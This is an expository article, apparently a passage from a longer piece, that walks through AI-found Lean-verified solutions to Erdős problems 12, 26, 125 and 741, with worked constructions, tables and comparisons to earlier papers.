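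In the toy example, the first block skips 126 because 120, 126 and 132 form a progression, so 126 divides 120 + 132 = 252. The rule that Erdős and Sárközy first considered, which covered sums of any two other members, would exclude 126. Property P allows us to keep it because 120 is smaller than 126. In the second block, we can keep all 15 numbers from 2,110 to 2,320 that leave remainder 10 on division by 15, rather than eight of them.

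The 1970 paper already used this observation for finite sets. In the set of integers from about 2x/3 to x, any three members a, b and c with a the smallest satisfy 2a < b + c < 3a, so a cannot divide b + c. Erdős and Sárközy believed that no set of integers up to x with property P is larger than this one, which has ⌊x/3⌋ + 1 members. That finite question is problem 13 in the catalogue and the subject of *On a problem of Erdős and Sárközy about sequences with no term dividing the sum of two larger terms* (2023).

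Without the progression-free sets, the construction becomes much simpler. The labels are still 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Block i consists of all integers between 2^(i³) and 1.1 × 2^(i³) that are multiples of the i-th label and leave remainder 1 on division by every earlier label. The first block is empty because no multiple of 3 lies between 2 and 2.2. The second is {265, 280}.

This set has property P. If b or c lies in a later block than a, their sum leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by a's label, as before. If all three lie in the same block, then b and c are larger than a but at most 1.1a, so b + c is larger than 2a and at most 2.2a, a range that contains no multiple of a. The argument also covers b = c, which Baier's definition of the rule includes and the Lean version leaves out.

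The next table compares each block's size with √N just before the following block begins, where the count is lowest relative to N.

| Block | Label | Remainder of the members | Start of the block | Number of members | √N just before the next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 on division by 15 | 256 | 2 | 11,585 |
| 3 | 7 | 91 on division by 105 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 128,000 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 4 | 11 | 946 on division by 1,155 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
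| 5 | 13 | 8,086 on division by 15,015 | 4.3 × 10³⁷ | 2.8 × 10³² | 3.2 × 10³² |
| 6 | 17 | 60,061 on division by 255,255 | 1.1 × 10⁶⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁵⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ |

The number of elements of the set up to N starts far below √N, nearly reaches it at block 5, and is millions of times larger than √N at block 6. From the end of block 6 onwards it stays above √N, which answers 12(i).

For 12(ii) we need a bound on the labels. There is always a prime between n and 2n (Bertrand's postulate), so the i-th label is at most 2^(i+1). From the third block on, the product of the first i labels is then at most 2^(i²). Block i contains roughly one in every such product of the integers in its range, so it has at least 2^(i³ − i² − 5) members. These are the only members we need to count until the end of block i + 1, where N is still below 2^(i³ + 3i² + 3i + 2). Between the ends of these two blocks, the count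 is therefore at least N raised to the power

(i³ − i² − 5) / (i³ + 3i² + 3i + 2).

The cubes dominate, so this exponent approaches 1. It is 0.67 at i = 10, 0.96 at i = 100 and 0.996 at i = 1,000. For any c > 0, the exponent eventually exceeds 1 − c and stays above it. This one set therefore rules out every c in 12(ii), without f or Behrend's spheres.

The simpler set is also very close to the one from 1970. Erdős and Sárközy made every later member leave remainder 1 on division by every earlier member, which required a factorial. Controlling the remainder on division by just one prime factor of each earlier member is enough. If all members of a block share that prime, the block adds only one condition for later blocks. A product of a few small primes then replaces the factorial, so the next block can start much sooner. The original block width, from y to 1.5y, can stay the same.

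Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that a "minor adjustment" to the 1970 construction would have answered both questions, and that this was discovered only after they had published the solutions. They do not specify the adjustment, but replacing the factorial with a product of labels works. Nobody had published this combination of ideas, although both were in print by 2016. The blocks are in the 1970 paper, and the prime that marks each part of the set is in the paper by Elsholtz and Planitzer, who used it with squares.

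The main text of the preprint presents 12(i) as an example of a sophisticated construction that combines the Chinese remainder theorem with progression-free sets. The proof is correct, but of these two tools it needs only the Chinese remainder theorem. Lean checks whether each step follows but does not flag unnecessary steps.

### Why the third question is still open

The new sets do not help with 12(iii), although they have almost N members up to N when measured by the exponent of N. A set must be denser than this for the sum of its reciprocals to be infinite. For instance, the sum is finite if the set's count up to N eventually stays below N/(log N)². The primes, with about N/log N members up to N, are just dense enough for an infinite sum.

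In the simpler construction, block i contributes roughly 0.095 divided by the product of the first i labels. The block {265, 280} contributes about 0.007, the next block about 0.0009, and the whole set less than 0.01. Moving the blocks closer together would change these amounts little, because a block's contribution depends on how thinly its members are spaced rather than on where it starts.

The obstacle applies to any construction that gives each new block its own label and requires the block's numbers to leave remainder 1 when divided by every earlier label. The labels must have no common factors and must be at least 3, so their product at least triples with every block. The blocks' contributions to the sum therefore shrink at least as fast as 1, 1/3, 1/9, ..., and the sum is finite. To get an infinite sum, a construction would have to keep the blocks from interfering without making each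 one several times sparser than the last.

Erdős and Sárközy suspected that no such set exists. They also guessed that the sum is below one fixed constant for all sets with property P, which is a stronger claim than 12(iii). Their theorem that these sets have density 0 is too weak to decide either claim, since the primes also have density 0.

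## Can shifting a set make its multiples cover almost all integers? (Problem 26, variant)

The set of multiples of A contains every positive integer that has a divisor in A. For A = {4, 6}, it begins 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 18, 20, 24 and covers a third of all integers. Adding a fixed number k to every member of A gives the shifted set A + k, whose multiples can cover a very different share. If A is the set of even numbers 2, 4, 6, ..., its multiples are just the even numbers. Shifting A by 1 gives 3, 5, 7, ..., whose multiples are all the positive integers except the powers of 2. Because the powers of 2 have density 0, the shift raises the coverage from 50% to 100%.

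Problem 26 asks whether a set can always be shifted so that its multiples cover almost all integers. AlphaProof Nexus proved that this can fail even when the set's reciprocals add up to infinity. It constructed such a set whose multiples cover at most about one third of the integers, whatever the shift.

### From Erdős's question to the Lean statement

In the mid-1990s, Erdős and Tenenbaum asked whether every infinite set has a shift whose multiples have density 1, and Ruzsa found a counterexample. Tenenbaum's weaker version asks only whether, for every ε > 0, some shift has multiples of density at least 1 − ε.

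Mathematicians call a set whose multiples have density 1 a Behrend sequence, after Felix Behrend, whose spheres appear in the proof of 12(ii). *A note on Behrend sequences* (Ruzsa and Tenenbaum, 1996) describes finding a general test for such sets as "very difficult, if not hopeless". But if no two members share a factor greater than 1, the set is a Behrend sequence exactly when its reciprocals add up to infinity. Without that assumption, an infinite sum is not enough. The reciprocals of the even numbers add up to infinity, but all multiples of even numbers are even, so they have density only 1/2.

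The share of the integers that the multiples of a set A cover is at most the sum of the reciprocals of its elements, because at most N/a of the integers up to N are multiples of a given element a. For the powers of 10, that sum is 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1000 + ... = 1/9. Shifting the set upwards makes every reciprocal smaller, so no upward shift can cover more than about 11% of the integers. If A may be any infinite set, the powers of 10 show that the answer to both Erdős's question and Tenenbaum's version is "no".

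Erdős could have seen this from a result he and Harold Davenport had proved by 1951, that the reciprocals of every Behrend sequence add up to infinity. A January 2026 copy of Bloom's catalogue entry, Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #26*, includes the remark that it is strange for Erdős to have asked the question more than 40 years later.

The problem becomes harder if the reciprocals of A must add up to infinity. The reciprocals of A + k then do too, because a + k is at most 2a once a reaches k, so the simple counting argument does not limit the coverage. The catalogue's wording of Tenenbaum's version omits this condition, which leaves a question with a one-line answer, but the Lean statement includes it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 26*, the documentation for the Lean file, calls such a set "thick" and includes the condition in both Erdős's question and Tenenbaum's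 version. The file also contains a lemma that the powers of a number greater than 1 are not thick, which rules out the example with powers of 10.

The answer to Erdős's question is also no for thick sets. In the comments on Bloom's site, van Doorn explained how to modify Ruzsa's counterexample so that its reciprocals add up to infinity. In January 2026 the catalogue still listed Tenenbaum's version as open.

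### Ruzsa's counterexample

Ruzsa assigned a different prime to each shift: 2 to shift 0, 3 to shift 1, 5 to shift 2, 7 to shift 3, and so on. He then chose the set's members one at a time, requiring that a member plus a shift be divisible by that shift's prime. The first member meets this condition for shift 0, the second for shifts 0 and 1, the third for shifts 0, 1 and 2, and so on. Because these are conditions on remainders modulo different primes, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that suitable members exist. The smallest increasing choices begin 2, 8, 38, 158.

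| Shift | Assigned prime | Members after the shift | The prime divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2, 8, 38, 158, ... | all members |
| 1 | 3 | 3, 9, 39, 159, ... | all members |
| 2 | 5 | 4, 10, 40, 160, ... | all from the second on |
| 3 | 7 | 5, 11, 41, 161, ... | all from the fourth on |

After a shift of 3, the set consists of 5, 11, 41 and infinitely many multiples of 7. Its multiples therefore include no integer that is divisible by none of 5, 7, 11 and 41. Such integers have density 4/5 × 6/7 × 10/11 × 40/41, or about 0.61, so the multiples cover at most 39% of the integers.

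Every other shift also gives a set whose members are all multiples of one prime, with finitely many exceptions. If the exceptions share factors, we can't multiply densities as above. But an inequality Behrend proved in 1948 shows that the uncovered share is still at least the corresponding product of factors 1 − 1/a. That product is positive, so no shift gives density 1.

The members of this set can grow so quickly that their reciprocals have a finite sum. A natural way to make the sum infinite is to replace each member with a long run of numbers that satisfy the same remainder conditions. Each shift still leaves only finitely many exceptional members, so some positive share of the integers remains uncovered. However, larger shifts have more exceptional members, so the uncovered share might shrink towards 0. To refute Tenenbaum's version, a proof must show that this share stays above the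 same positive level for every shift.

### The construction

The new set also has a prime for each shift, but the primes start at 29. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the unshifted set must also satisfy the bound. We can assign 29 to shift 0, 31 to shift 1, 37 to shift 2, and so on.

The number 31,929 meets the conditions for the first three shifts:

- 31,929 = 29 × 1,101
- 31,930 = 31 × 1,030
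- 31,931 = 37 × 863

Adding 29 × 31 × 37 = 33,263 any number of times preserves all three conditions, so 65,192 and 98,455 work as well.

The set consists of blocks of such numbers. The first block is a run of consecutive integers with no remainder conditions. If the set has M members before a later block starts, that block must satisfy the conditions for at least the first 10M shifts. We start the block with a number beyond the previous block that meets these conditions, then repeatedly add the product of the assigned primes to get the other members. The block ends as soon as the reciprocals of its members total at least 0.1.

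Every block ends, because the reciprocals of equally spaced numbers add up to infinity, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does, though more slowly if the steps are large. A block's total can't exceed 0.2, because each reciprocal is at most 0.1 once the numbers have reached 10. Each block therefore contributes between 0.1 and 0.2, and infinitely many blocks give an infinite sum.

The blocks become extremely long. Suppose the first block is {5}, whose reciprocal is 0.2. The second block must then satisfy conditions for ten shifts, which involve the primes from 29 to 67. The product of these primes is about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, so consecutive members of the block are that far apart. For their reciprocals to total 0.1, the last member must be about e^(3.5 × 10¹⁵) times the first, which gives it more than a quadrillion digits. The third block must satisfy conditions for at least ten times as many shifts as there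 are members so far.

In Problem 12, each block had to be narrow, so its reciprocals contributed less and less as more conditions were added. Here a block can be as long as needed, so similar blocks can have an infinite sum of reciprocals.

### Bounding the coverage for every shift

Let p be the prime assigned to a fixed shift k. The first few blocks were built without a condition for k, but all later blocks have one. We can bound the coverage from three groups of members separately and then add the bounds.

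The later blocks contain infinitely many members, but adding k makes each one a multiple of p. Their multiples are then also multiples of p, so together they cover at most 1/p of the integers, which is at most 1/29.

The last block without a condition for k contributes at most 0.2, because the reciprocals of its members sum to at most that before the shift, and the shift only makes them smaller.

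The blocks before that one contribute less than 0.1 after the shift, even though the sum of their reciprocals before it can be as large as we like (a hundred such blocks contribute at least 10). These earlier blocks have only finitely many members, say M. The next block has conditions for at least the first 10M shifts but none for k, so k must be at least 10M. After the shift, each of the M members is larger than k, so their reciprocals sum to less than M/k, which is at most 0.1.

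Adding the three bounds gives

0.1 + 0.2 + 1/29 ≈ 0.334.

This limits the upper density of the multiples, which need not have a natural density. About two thirds of the integers remain uncovered whatever the shift, so Tenenbaum's version fails for every ε below about 0.66.

With {5} as the first block, the coverage is always below 0.334. For shifts from 0 to 9, there are no earlier blocks, and the bound is 0.2 + 1/29, or about 0.23. For larger shifts, the assigned prime is at least 71, so the bound is 0.3 + 1/71, or about 0.31.

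### The stated bound and the first block

Tsoukalas and colleagues give a theorem with a bound of only 3/4. Any single bound below 1 that holds for all shifts would refute Tenenbaum's version, so a better one was unnecessary. The primes also don't need to start at 29. If they started at 2, the three terms would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and their sum of 0.8 would still be below 1.

The same argument gives a much stronger result with other parameters. Suppose each block's reciprocals total between 0.0025 and 0.005, the assigned primes are all larger than 400, and each new block satisfies conditions for at least 400 times as many shifts as the set has members so far. The three terms are then at most 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0025, so the set's multiples cover at most 1% of the integers after any shift, even though its reciprocals still have an infinite sum. We can replace 1% with any positive share. Tenenbaum's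 version is therefore false even if it is weakened to say that every thick set can be shifted to cover some fixed positive share of the integers.

The written proof has a small gap at the start of the first block. Since that block has no remainder conditions, its members are consecutive integers, and the proof requires only that the starting remainder be positive. If the remainder is 1, the first member is 2, and its reciprocal of 0.5 exceeds the limit of 0.2. The first member must be at least 5. A first member from 5 to 10 can form the block by itself, but if it is larger, the block needs more members for the sum of their reciprocals to reach 0.1.

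This gap does not affect the theorem. If the first block were {2}, it would cover at most half of the integers after any shift. For the shifts without earlier blocks, the total would be at most 0.5 + 1/29, or about 0.53, which is above 0.334 but still below 3/4. The gap is also only in the prose proof, and Lean checked a separate formal proof.

### What the proof adds to Ruzsa's idea

Tsoukalas and colleagues point out the connection with Ruzsa's example. Both constructions assign a prime to each shift and use the Chinese remainder theorem to make all but finitely many of the shifted members divisible by that prime. Long blocks then make the sum of reciprocals infinite. Tenenbaum's version also requires deciding, before starting each block, how many shifts to prepare for. Preparing for ten times as many shifts as there are members so far keeps the contribution of the earlier blocks below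 0.1, however many blocks there are.

This step takes one line to check, and Ruzsa's example and van Doorn's modification were both available before the system ran. A specialist trying to extend them might well have found the same proof quickly. But the catalogue recorded no such attempt, and Tenenbaum's version had been in print since the 1990s.

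## How dense are the sums of base-3 and base-4 numbers with digits 0 and 1? (Problem 125)

Unlike Problems 12 and 26, Problem 125 does not ask for a set with some property, because it names its two sets explicitly. A contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B contains the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1:

- A = {0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27, 28, ...}
- B = {0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, 65, ...}

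The members of A are the sums of distinct powers of 3, and the members of B are the sums of distinct powers of 4. The question is what share of the whole numbers belongs to the sumset A + B. Erdős expected the sumset to have positive density. AlphaProof Nexus proved that its lower density is 0, so for suitable large N, the share of numbers below N that belong to A + B is as close to 0 as we like.

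This is hard to see from small cases. Every number from 0 to 61 is in A + B, but 62 and 63 are not. The largest member of A below 81 is 40 (1111 in base 3), and the largest member of B below 64 is 21 (111 in base 4), so sums of these smaller members reach at most 61, and every other sum is at least 64. Below 243, the only missing numbers are 62, 63, 143, 144 and the 36 numbers from 207 to 242, so A + B contains 203 of the 243 numbers, or 83.5%.

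### More pairs than numbers

A is the set of values of the map f from the proof of 12(i), where f(n) is the number whose base-3 digits are the base-2 digits of n. So A has 2^k members below 3^k, or roughly N^0.631 up to N (0.631 ≈ log 2/log 3). By the same reasoning, B has roughly N^0.5 members up to N.

The members of A and B up to N form about N^1.131 pairs, which is more than N. For example, A has 4,096 members below 3^12 and B has 1,024 members below 4^10. These form 4.2 million pairs, but no sum exceeds 615,245, so each number up to that point has nearly seven pairs on average.

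If the exponents add up to less than 1, as they do for bases 3 and 7 (0.987), there are too few pairs to cover a positive share of the numbers, so the density is 0. For bases 3 and 4, counting pairs doesn't settle the question. The sums could be spread evenly enough to cover a positive share, or so many pairs could have the same sum that large gaps remain.

### Bounds from 1996 to 2024

Burr, Erdős and colleagues asked this question in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996), which examines when sums of distinct powers include every sufficiently large integer. They wrote "positive density" without specifying which kind. The Lean statement specified lower density after the system had disproved a version with natural density.

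Melfi's *On certain positive integer sequences* states the question more precisely. Erdős wanted a proof that the k-th number in A + B is at most a constant times k, which is equivalent to A + B having positive lower density.

Giuseppe Melfi proved in 2001 that A + B has at least a constant multiple of N^0.965 members up to N. Hasler and Melfi raised the exponent to 0.97777 in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (2024). They used the fact that every new power of 3 or 4 adds a shifted copy of the earlier sums. Where copies overlap, the same number may be counted twice, so they calculated the share of numbers guaranteed to remain covered. That share depends on the ratio between a power of 4 and the power of 3 just below it. On average over all ratios, the guaranteed share falls by about 21% each time N grows by a factor of about 40,000, which is why the exponent is 0.97777 rather than 1.

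Their method includes two groups of seven or nine consecutive powers in each step. A third group would probably have improved the exponent, but they judged the computation infeasible.

Hasler and Melfi also proved that the lower density of A + B is at most 1015/1458, or about 69.6%. They left open whether the density is positive, both for bases 3 and 4 and for a wider class of bases.

### What would happen if a power of 3 equalled a power of 4

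The only power of 3 that is also a power of 4 is 1, because powers of 3 are odd and all other powers of 4 are even. But suppose 3^k and 4^m were the same number M.

We could then split each member of A into its last k digits and the digits before them. The last k digits are at most 11...1 in base 3, which is (M − 1)/2. The last m digits of a member of B are at most 11...1 in base 4, which is (M − 1)/3. Together they add up to less than 5M/6. The leading digits form a member of A and a member of B, and their sum y is again in A + B. Every sum would therefore have the form

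My + c, with y in A + B and c less than 5M/6.

Divide the whole numbers into intervals of length M, starting at 0, M, 2M and so on. If y is not in A + B, the interval that starts at My contains no sums. If y is in A + B, the last sixth of the interval still contains none. The share of sums below M × N₀ would therefore be at most 5/6 of the share below N₀.

The actual proof uses powers that are only nearly equal and keeps track of the error.

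### The step from one scale to a larger one

Let N₀ be the starting scale, and suppose that 3^k is slightly smaller than 4^m. Take any sum x = a + b below 3^k × N₀ and split both terms:

- a = 3^k × a₁ + a₀, where a₀ is at most (3^k − 1)/2
- b = 4^m × b₁ + b₀, where b₀ is at most (4^m − 1)/3

Removing the last digits of a number does not introduce new digits, so a₁ is in A and b₁ is in B. With y = a₁ + b₁, we can write

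x = 3^k × y + c, where c = (4^m − 3^k) × b₁ + a₀ + b₀.

For example, take k = 5 and m = 4, so the powers are 243 and 256. The number 283 = 243 + 40 is in A, and 277 = 256 + 21 is in B. Their sum is 560, which is 2 × 243 plus a remainder of 13 + 40 + 21 = 74. The 13 comes from replacing 256 with 243.

Since x is below 3^k × N₀, y is below N₀, and b₁ is at most N₀ − 1. The remainder c is therefore at most

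C = (4^m − 3^k)(N₀ − 1) + (3^k − 1)/2 + (4^m − 1)/3.

Each sum x is determined by y and c. There are C + 1 possible values of c, so the number of sums below 3^k × N₀ is at most C + 1 times the number below N₀. The interval has become 3^k times longer. The share of sums is therefore multiplied by at most (C + 1)/3^k, which is roughly

5/6 + N₀ × (4^m − 3^k)/3^k.

The share must fall if this factor is below 1, which requires the relative difference between the two powers to be less than about 1/(6N₀). If 4^m is the smaller power, the same argument works with M = 4^m, and the error term becomes (3^k − 4^m) × a₁.

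### Trying 243 and 256

The powers 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256 differ by 5.3%, which is good enough only for tiny starting scales:

| N₀ | Largest possible remainder C | Factor (C + 1)/243 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 219 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 232 | 0.959 |
| 4 | 245 | 1.012 |

The row for N₀ = 1 corresponds to the gap from 207 to 242. For N₀ = 3, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 are all in A + B, so at most 3 × 233 = 699 of the numbers from 0 to 728 are sums. The actual number is 626, or 85.9%. From N₀ = 4 onwards, the factor exceeds 1, so the bound is useless.

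The share rises from 83.5% below 243 to 85.9% below 729 because there are two ways to get y = 1, by including 243 in a or 256 in b. This gives two copies of the earlier sums, shifted by 13, and each copy fills the gaps in the other, so every number from 243 to 462 is a sum. For larger N₀, the shifts add up and can also fill the empty sixth of an interval, so the powers have to agree more closely.

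### Closer powers: 3^53 and 4^42

3^53 and 4^42 are both about 1.9 × 10²⁵, and 3^53 is only 0.21% larger. The factor is now below 1 for every starting scale N₀ up to 80. For N₀ = 3 it is 0.839, so A + B contains at most 83.9% of the numbers below 3 × 4^42.

To find such pairs, we look for multiples of log 4/log 3 ≈ 1.26186 that are close to whole numbers. If m times this number is close to k, then 4^m is close to 3^k.

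| Powers | m × log 4/log 3 | Difference between the powers | Largest N₀ with a factor below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3^5 and 4^4 | 5.047 | 5.3% | 3 |
| 3^53 and 4^42 | 52.998 | 0.21% | 80 |
| 3^665 and 4^527 | 664.99996 | 0.0044% | 3,818 |

With the last pair we can start at N₀ = 243, where the share is 83.5%. The factor is 0.844, so the share below 243 × 4^527, a 320-digit number, is at most about 70.5%.

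We can find the arbitrarily close pairs used in the proof with Dirichlet's approximation theorem. The number log 4/log 3 is irrational, because if it were a fraction k/m, then 4^m would equal 3^k, which is impossible.

For a large whole number Q, we multiply log 4/log 3 by each of 0, 1, 2, ..., Q and keep only the part of each product after the decimal point. This gives Q + 1 numbers between 0 and 1. If we divide that range into Q equal intervals, two of the numbers must fall into the same one. Subtracting the two original products gives an m between 1 and Q for which m × log 4/log 3 is less than 1/Q away from a whole number k. The powers 4^m and 3^k then differ by at most about 1.1/Q in relative terms. The difference is never exactly 0, so increasing Q must eventually produce new pairs with larger exponents.

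### Repeating the step

Tsoukalas and colleagues choose the powers so that the factor is at most 0.99. From any starting scale N₀, this gives a larger scale N₁ where the share is at most 99% of the share at N₀. They then use N₁ as the starting scale and look for a much closer pair of powers. After r steps the share is at most 0.99^r, which tends to 0 as r grows, so the lower density is 0.

The full factor of 5/6 allows a shorter ending. For any fixed N₀, closer and closer powers bring the factor as near to 5/6 as we like, at arbitrarily large scales, so the lower density d is at most 5/6 of the share below N₀. We can choose N₀ so that this share is as close to d as we like. Hence d ≤ (5/6)d, and since d can't be negative, d = 0.

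This also shows how close the 2024 paper came to the answer. The share below 243 is 203/243, and

5/6 × 203/243 = 1015/1458,

which is exactly the upper bound that Hasler and Melfi proved. They had used nearly equal powers to carry out the step once, from a starting scale of 243. The missing idea was to repeat it from a scale where the share had already fallen.

Computer experiments could hardly have suggested the answer. The exponents needed for the next step are typically about as large as the current scale, so each new scale is exponentially larger than the last. After the 320-digit number, the next one is typically so large that its digit count is itself a number with more than 300 digits. The proof guarantees a share below 50% only one step after that, though the share may fall below 50% earlier.

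### Other bases

The factor 5/6 is 1/(3 − 1) + 1/(4 − 1). For any finite list of bases, the corresponding factor is the sum of 1/(a − 1) over all bases a. If this factor is below 1, the same argument shows that the sums have lower density 0. This only requires a power of each base such that all these powers are nearly equal, and a version of Dirichlet's theorem for several numbers provides them.

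Burr and colleagues had asked a more general question, whether the density is positive whenever there are enough combinations to make it possible, meaning that the values of log 2/log a for the bases a add up to more than 1. Melfi had already found a counterexample in 2001, the bases 3, 9 and 81. Powers of 9 and 81 are also powers of 3, so we can write all the sums in base 81. Each digit is a sum of some of the numbers 1, 1, 1, 3, 9, 9 and 27. These have 128 combinations but give only 42 different digits, the largest of which is 51. Since only 42 of the 81 possible digits occur, the density is 0.

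This example depends on bases that share powers. Melfi therefore conjectured that the lower density is positive if no two of the bases share a factor. The new proof refutes this conjecture for 3 and 4. The general argument also refutes it for 3 and 5, whose exponents add up to 1.06 but whose factor is only 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Bases without common factors never share a power, but their powers are nearly equal often enough to reduce the density of the sums in the same way at certain scales.

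The argument stops working when the factor reaches 1, as it does if we allow powers of 7 as well as powers of 3 and 4, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Burr and colleagues had conjectured that, when no integer greater than 1 divides all the bases, the sums include every sufficiently large integer if and only if the factor is at least 1.

### The upper density

It is still unknown whether the upper density of A + B is positive or 0. The proof cannot decide this because it controls the share only at special scales, where N₀ is small compared with the accuracy of the match between the powers. Further out, the shifted copies spread over the whole interval and can fill the gaps again, as they did between 243 and 729. The average number of pairs per integer also grows roughly like N^0.13, which gives more pairs to fill the gaps, but we can infer little from an average about how many integers have no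 pair. The lower bound of N^0.97777 does not settle the question either, because it allows the share to tend to 0.

To prove that the upper density is positive, one would have to show that the gaps fill up enough again at infinitely many scales. A proof that it is 0 would need some loss that the later copies never make up for. There appears to have been no published progress on either since May 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom nevertheless count Problem 125 among the four the system resolved unambiguously. Their classification fits Melfi's version of the question, since a lower density of 0 means that no constant multiple of k bounds the k-th sum.

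## Can a set be split so that both parts keep large sumsets? (Problem 741, both parts)

Problem 741 asks what happens to the sumset A + A when we split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, and add only numbers from the same part. For example, if we split {1, 2, 5} into {1, 5} and {2}, the first part gives the sums 2, 6 and 10, and the second gives 4. We lose 3 = 1 + 2 and 7 = 2 + 5 because each adds numbers from different parts.

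The problem has two parts:

- 741(i): If A + A has positive upper density, can we always split A so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive upper density?
- 741(ii): Is there a basis of order 2 such that, however we split it, A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ never both have bounded gaps?

AlphaProof Nexus proved that both answers are yes. The first answer, that a good split always exists, is compatible with the second, that some sets have none, because the two questions set different standards for a good split. The first requires only positive upper density, which a sumset can have while being very sparse in places, whereas the second requires bounded gaps, a condition on every stretch of the number line. If the gaps never exceed L, every L consecutive numbers include a member, so the lower density is at least 1/L. The converse is false, because deleting the k numbers after 100^k for every k leaves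 a set with density 1 but arbitrarily long gaps.

Erdős published both questions in *Some problems in number theory, combinatorics and combinatorial geometry* (1994). Bloom's catalogue credits them to Erdős and Stefan Burr, who also worked together on Problem 125. According to a January 2026 copy of the catalogue entry (Open-access mathematical research insights, *Problem #741*), Erdős thought he could construct a basis of the kind described in 741(ii) but "could never quite finish the proof".

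### Splitting a set into alternating intervals

The proof of 741(i) by Tsoukalas and colleagues cuts the number line at fast-growing points M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. The members of A between M₀ and M₁ go to A₁, those between M₁ and M₂ go to A₂, and later intervals keep alternating between A₁ and A₂. Any members up to M₀ go to A₂.

The easier case is when A itself has positive upper density. Suppose A contains at least 20% of the numbers up to N for infinitely many N. We choose the cutting points from these values of N and make each at least 20 times as large as the one before. The members of A up to the previous point then make up at most 5% of the numbers up to the new one, so the members between the two points make up at least 15%. These all go into the same part. A₁ therefore contains at least 15% of the numbers up to each of M₁, M₃, M₅ and so on, and A₂ does the same for M₂, M₄, M₆ and so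 on.

Both parts thus have positive upper density, and so do their sumsets. For any a in A₁, adding a to every member of A₁ shifts the set without changing its upper density, and the shifted set lies inside A₁ + A₁.

### When the set itself has density 0

The argument fails if A has density 0, since neither part can then have positive density. A + A can still be large. The set B from Problem 125, whose members have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4, gives an example. Let 2B be the set of their doubles, which have only the digits 0 and 2, and let A consist of all members of B and 2B:

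A = {0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 17, 20, 21, 32, ...}

A has only 16,383 members below 4^13 (about 67 million), and its density is 0. But every natural number is a sum of two members, because we can build each base-4 digit separately as 0 + 0, 1 + 0, 0 + 2 or 1 + 2. For example, 27 is 123 in base 4, which is 101 + 022, or 17 + 10 in decimal.

The obvious split of A, into B and 2B, leaves both parts with sparse sumsets. Sums of two members of B have only the base-4 digits 0, 1 and 2, so they make up 2.4% of the numbers below 4^13, and this share tends to 0 as the range grows. Sums of two members of 2B are the doubles of these, so they are even sparser. Nearly every number can therefore be written as a sum of two members of A only by taking one from B and the other from 2B.

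The alternating intervals avoid this problem by making one part's members much smaller than most of the other's. Suppose that all members of A₂ up to N are at most K. Then

(members of A + A up to N) ≤ (members of A₁ + A₁ up to N) + (K + 1) × (members of A up to N).

To prove this, take any sum x + y that is at most N. If x and y are both in A₁, the first term on the right counts the sum. Otherwise at least one of them, say x, is in A₂ and is therefore one of the K + 1 numbers from 0 to K, while y is a member of A up to N. Different sums come from different pairs, so the number of these sums is at most K + 1 times the number of members of A up to N.

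If K stays fixed while N grows, the last term becomes negligible compared with N, because A has density 0. This distinguishes the two cases. If A contained 20% of the numbers, the last term would exceed N as soon as K reached 5, and the bound would be useless.

Now suppose that A + A contains at least a share c of the numbers up to N for infinitely many N. Once we have fixed a cutting point M, we choose the next one, N, far enough out to satisfy two conditions:

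- A + A has at least cN members up to N.
- (M + 1) × (members of A up to N) is at most cN/4.

The first condition holds for infinitely many N and the second for all sufficiently large N, so some N satisfies both. If the interval from M to N belongs to A₁, every member of A₂ up to N is at most M. The bound with K = M then shows that A₁ + A₁ has at least cN − cN/4 = 3cN/4 members up to N. The two parts swap roles at the next cutting point N′, so A₂ + A₂ has at least 3cN′/4 members up to N′. This happens infinitely often for each part, so both sumsets have positive upper density.

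In the example with B and 2B, suppose the members of A₂ below 4^13 are all at most 1,000. Then at most 1,001 × 16,383 (about 16.4 million) of the sums below 4^13 involve a member of A₂. That is 24% of the numbers in this range, so A₁ + A₁ contains at least 75% of them. The true share is higher, because the bound counts all 1,001 numbers from 0 to 1,000 and only 63 of them are in A. If A₂ then contains every member of A from 4^13 to 4^29 (about 2.9 × 10¹⁷), A₂ + A₂ contains about three quarters of the numbers below 4^29 by the same calculation.

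We can replace the quarter in the second condition with smaller and smaller fractions as the construction proceeds. When A has density 0, both sumsets then have the same upper density as A + A. When A has positive upper density, sometimes every split leaves at least one sumset with a smaller upper density than A + A. For example, if A consists of the even numbers and 1, every natural number is a sum of two elements of A, but the part without 1 produces only even sums, which have density at most 1/2.

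### Random splits and lower density

The split can also be random. Suppose we toss a coin for each member of A to decide which part it joins. Two different members both land in A₁ with probability 1/4, so on average A₁ + A₁ contains at least a quarter of the sums in A + A up to any N. If A₁ + A₁ were certain to have density 0, its average share would tend to 0, which it does not. So A₁ + A₁ has positive upper density with positive probability.

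In fact, this probability is 1. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, an event that no finite number of the tosses can affect has probability 0 or 1. Moving finitely many members into or out of A₁ cannot change whether A₁ + A₁ has positive upper density. If A₁ has positive upper density, so does the sumset, both before and after the move. If A₁ has density 0, the move adds or removes only finitely many shifted copies of a set of density 0. The same argument applies to A₂, so a random split works for 741(i) with probability 1, and splits like the one into B and 2B are exceptional.

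Splitting the set into alternating intervals requires only a counting argument, but it leaves huge gaps in each part. When A₁ receives the interval from M to N, A₂ has no members between M and N, so its sums up to N are at most 2M. If N is a million times M, A₂ + A₂ contains at most about two in a million of the numbers up to N. If the ratio N/M grows without bound from one interval to the next, both sumsets have lower density 0. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, the documentation for the Lean file, also records a yes answer to the version of 741(i) that uses lower density throughout, but that version needs a different split.

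### A basis with empty zones

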